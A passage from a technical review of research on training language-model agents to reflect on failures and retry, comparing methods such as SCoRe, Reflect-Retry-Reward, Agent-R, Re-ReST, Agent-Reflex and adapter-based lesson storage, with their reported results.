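Revision went from harmful to helpful mainly because the model changed far fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of right answers it changed to wrong ones fell from 30% to about 2%, while the share of wrong answers it corrected rose only from about 10% to 15%.

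Kumar and colleagues also compared revision with making more attempts. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote over independent solutions gained 7.4 points over a single solution. When half of the 32 were first answers and half were revisions, the gain was 10.5 points. This is good evidence that the trained revisions helped more than plain retries. But SCoRe has no separate reflection step. The model gets a fixed instruction to correct any error and then writes a new solution, so the experiment doesn't test whether explaining the error would help.

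### Rewarding the reflection itself

Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025), in *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, trained the reflection directly. When a model fails a task, it writes a reflection and tries again with the reflection in its prompt. If the second attempt succeeds, the training rewards the tokens of the reflection and leaves out those of the answer. The size of the reward depends on how the attempt compares with others in the same group:

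Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Rᵢ is 1 if attempt i succeeded and 0 if it failed. A reflection that led to success when most others led to failure therefore gets a strong positive training signal. If all the attempts in the group have the same result, their reflections get no training signal.

One training method rewards a reflection when the next attempt succeeds, which is close to rewarding it for being useful. A retry can also succeed by luck after a useless reflection, but over many examples the useful ones should lead to success more often. Training raised success after reflection by up to 34.7 percentage points in a task where the model writes an equation that reaches a target number, and by up to 18.1 points in calling software functions.

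Much of the gain appeared on the first attempt, before the model had written any reflection. Training raised the first-attempt success rate of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, from about 6% to about 35% on the equations, and its success rate after a reflection from about 10% to 45%. The trained model fixed roughly 16% of its failures on the second attempt, compared with 4% before training. Better reflections could explain some of that improvement, but a model that much better at the task would also fix more failures just by trying again.

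The researchers could have separated the two by giving the trained model's reflections to the untrained model. If the untrained model then did much better than with its own reflections, the improvement would be due to the text of the reflections.

*Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared its full method with a version trained without reflection. In the full method, the model attempts a task, reflects, tries again and can store the reflection for later tasks. With Qwen3-4B in FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes, removing reflection slowed learning and lowered the final reward. Letting the model reflect but not store its reflections also slowed learning. But with Olmo3-7B in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the model did slightly better without stored reflections. The paper suggests that inaccurate early reflections can persist in memory and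 make recovery harder. The comparison shows that reflection helped training, at least in FrozenLake, but not how much the model depended on the content of each reflection.

### Training agents on repaired trajectories

An agent's mistake may come many steps before its trial fails, so researchers have to decide where in the trajectory a correction should start. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-R*, collected successful and failed trajectories that began in the same way. The model being trained looked through each failed trajectory for the first step it could recognise as an error. The program cut the trajectory there and attached the rest of a successful one:

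shared start → wrong steps → "my approach was flawed" → successful steps

Fine-tuning on these spliced trajectories teaches the agent to change course soon after a mistake instead of continuing to the end. The model can spot errors earlier as it improves, so the researchers repeated the process. The trained agents scored 5.6 points higher than the baselines across WebShop, a science game and a crafting game.

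The reflections in these examples are stock sentences that admit an error without explaining it. Agent-R therefore trains the agent to change course, but only the successful steps show it what to do instead.

Reflection can also help produce training data without appearing in it. In *Re-ReST*, Dou, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained agents on their own successful attempts. A second model used feedback from the environment to correct failed attempts, and the successful corrections also became training data. Training on unaided successes alone raised performance by 28.4 points on ALFWorld and 7.6 on HotpotQA, and adding the corrected attempts raised it by another 14.1 and 2.0. The trained agent needs no reflections at run time, so the extra gain may come from having more good examples, particularly of tasks the agent could not yet solve alone.

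*Agent-Reflex* combines several of these ideas to train agents to handle unreliable tools. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) logged 177,700 replies from real tools and sorted the 24,510 errors, such as timeouts, into eight groups. They then inserted these kinds of errors into 557 simulated environments. Nine models attempted the same tasks, and an analysing model compared their successes and failures to write 1,170 short recovery rules.

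To make training examples, the program returns a failed attempt to the point of its first error and adds the relevant rule to the prompt as a hint. The model continues from there. If it completes the task, the program deletes the hint and stores the rest:

generate: y ~ M(· | history, hint)

train on: (history, y), only if y succeeds

An agent in real use will not have the hint, so it has to learn to respond correctly without it. The final check also removes continuations in which the model writes a sensible diagnosis but still fails. In other examples, the model restarts the task with the hint, or a simulated user points out the mistake.

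The first kind of example may not teach recovery. The program restores the environment to its state before the wrong step. If the history also stops there, the example shows the agent acting correctly the first time, with no mistake to reflect on.

A final stage uses reinforcement learning in which some tools fail. The model also scores each token of its own output with and without the hint, and the training favours tokens that the hint makes more likely. This resembles Anchor's test, but this stage uses the comparison to update the model's weights rather than to choose which lessons to keep.

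Dong and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B, which averaged 40.2 across five tests of tool use. Reflexion raised this to 44.7 and Agent-Reflex to 58.6. Agent-R scored 40.1, no better than the untrained model, but the researchers had to reproduce it themselves and used different tests from the original. The next table shows results on customer-service tasks from τ²-Bench, where the researchers could make the tools unreliable. EnvScaler trains agents in many simulated environments without focusing on reflection.

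| Agent | Reliable tools | Unreliable tools | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26.2 | 14.1 | 54% |
| Reflexion | 34.5 | 17.2 | 50% |
| Agent-R | 30.6 | 14.5 | 47% |
| EnvScaler | 37.9 | 20.8 | 55% |
| Agent-Reflex | 62.1 | 38.4 | 62% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.0 | 61.0 | 75% |

Agent-Reflex did far better than the other small agents, whether the tools were reliable or not. It kept a somewhat larger share of its score than they did when the tools failed, so it probably learned something about recovering from failures. But most of its advantage seems to come from being a better agent in general.

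Dong and colleagues also left out one part of the training at a time. Leaving out the continuations from the first error caused the largest drop in the average score under tool failures and confusing user messages, from 45.9 to 41.3, so those examples were useful. But they didn't edit or remove the trained agent's written reflections, so the result doesn't show whether those reflections guide its actions.

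### Turning a reflection into extra weights

The self-directed repair method in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* stores the lesson in extra weights instead of the prompt. After a failure, the agent reflects on its trajectory and writes up to 24 short examples of how to behave instead. The program uses these to train an adapter, a small set of weights about 0.02% of the size of the model, while the model's own weights stay fixed. This takes about eight minutes on one high-end graphics processor. The agent then tries again with the adapter loaded. If it still fails, the program removes the adapter and gives the original model a last attempt, with a note that an earlier attempt failed.

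The reflection step receives only the general type of failure, such as a wrong answer or too many steps, and not the correct answer or the results of hidden tests. The program still needs a signal that the attempt failed, which in these tests came from an answer key or another grader.

The paper compares the method with plain retrying and ordinary written reflections. On GAIA, a set of 165 research questions that require tools such as web search, Qwen3.6-27B answered 64 correctly on its first attempt. The table gives the totals after further attempts.

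| Method | Correct answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 64 | 38.8% |
| Reflection placed in the prompt | 75 | 45.5% |
| Three plain attempts | 82 | 49.7% |
| Adapter, then a plain attempt if needed | 92 | 55.8% |

With at most three attempts per question, the full method recovered 28 answers, while plain retrying with the same limit recovered 18. Seven of the 28 came from the full method's final plain attempt, so the adapters account for 21, which is still more than plain retrying recovered. Placing the reflection in the prompt did worse than plain retrying, although it may have had fewer attempts.

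The researchers also deliberately loaded the wrong adapter, the one from the least similar task. The agent then recovered from 9.6% of its failures, compared with 27.7% for the full method, and did worse than with a plain retry. Among these training methods, this test is the closest to a control with altered reflections, and it shows that the content of the lesson mattered. It doesn't show how much the right lesson helped compared with a harmless one, since a bad adapter can disrupt the model in ways that an irrelevant sentence would not. The comparison is also uneven, because the two rates probably come from different numbers of failures. The full method started with 101, and 9.6% of 101 is not a whole number.

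When the same mistakes came up three more times, most of the method's advantage over plain retrying came from GAIA, where it solved 20 of 101 cases every time, compared with 7 for plain retrying. On Terminal-Bench, it solved 7 of 44 every time, compared with 6.

Some lessons also worked on new tasks. The researchers trained 28 adapters on failures from the easiest GAIA questions and used them on 86 harder ones. The agent answered 44 correctly with the adapters, compared with 35 on its first attempt and 37 when given two attempts without them.

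An adapter takes up no room in the prompt, and the agent cannot overlook it as it might overlook a sentence. But a person cannot read an adapter's weights to find out what the agent has learned. If the agent's memory contains the sentence "always check the full order history", a person can read it, correct it or move it to another model. The program can unload an adapter, but the adapter works only with the model it was trained for.
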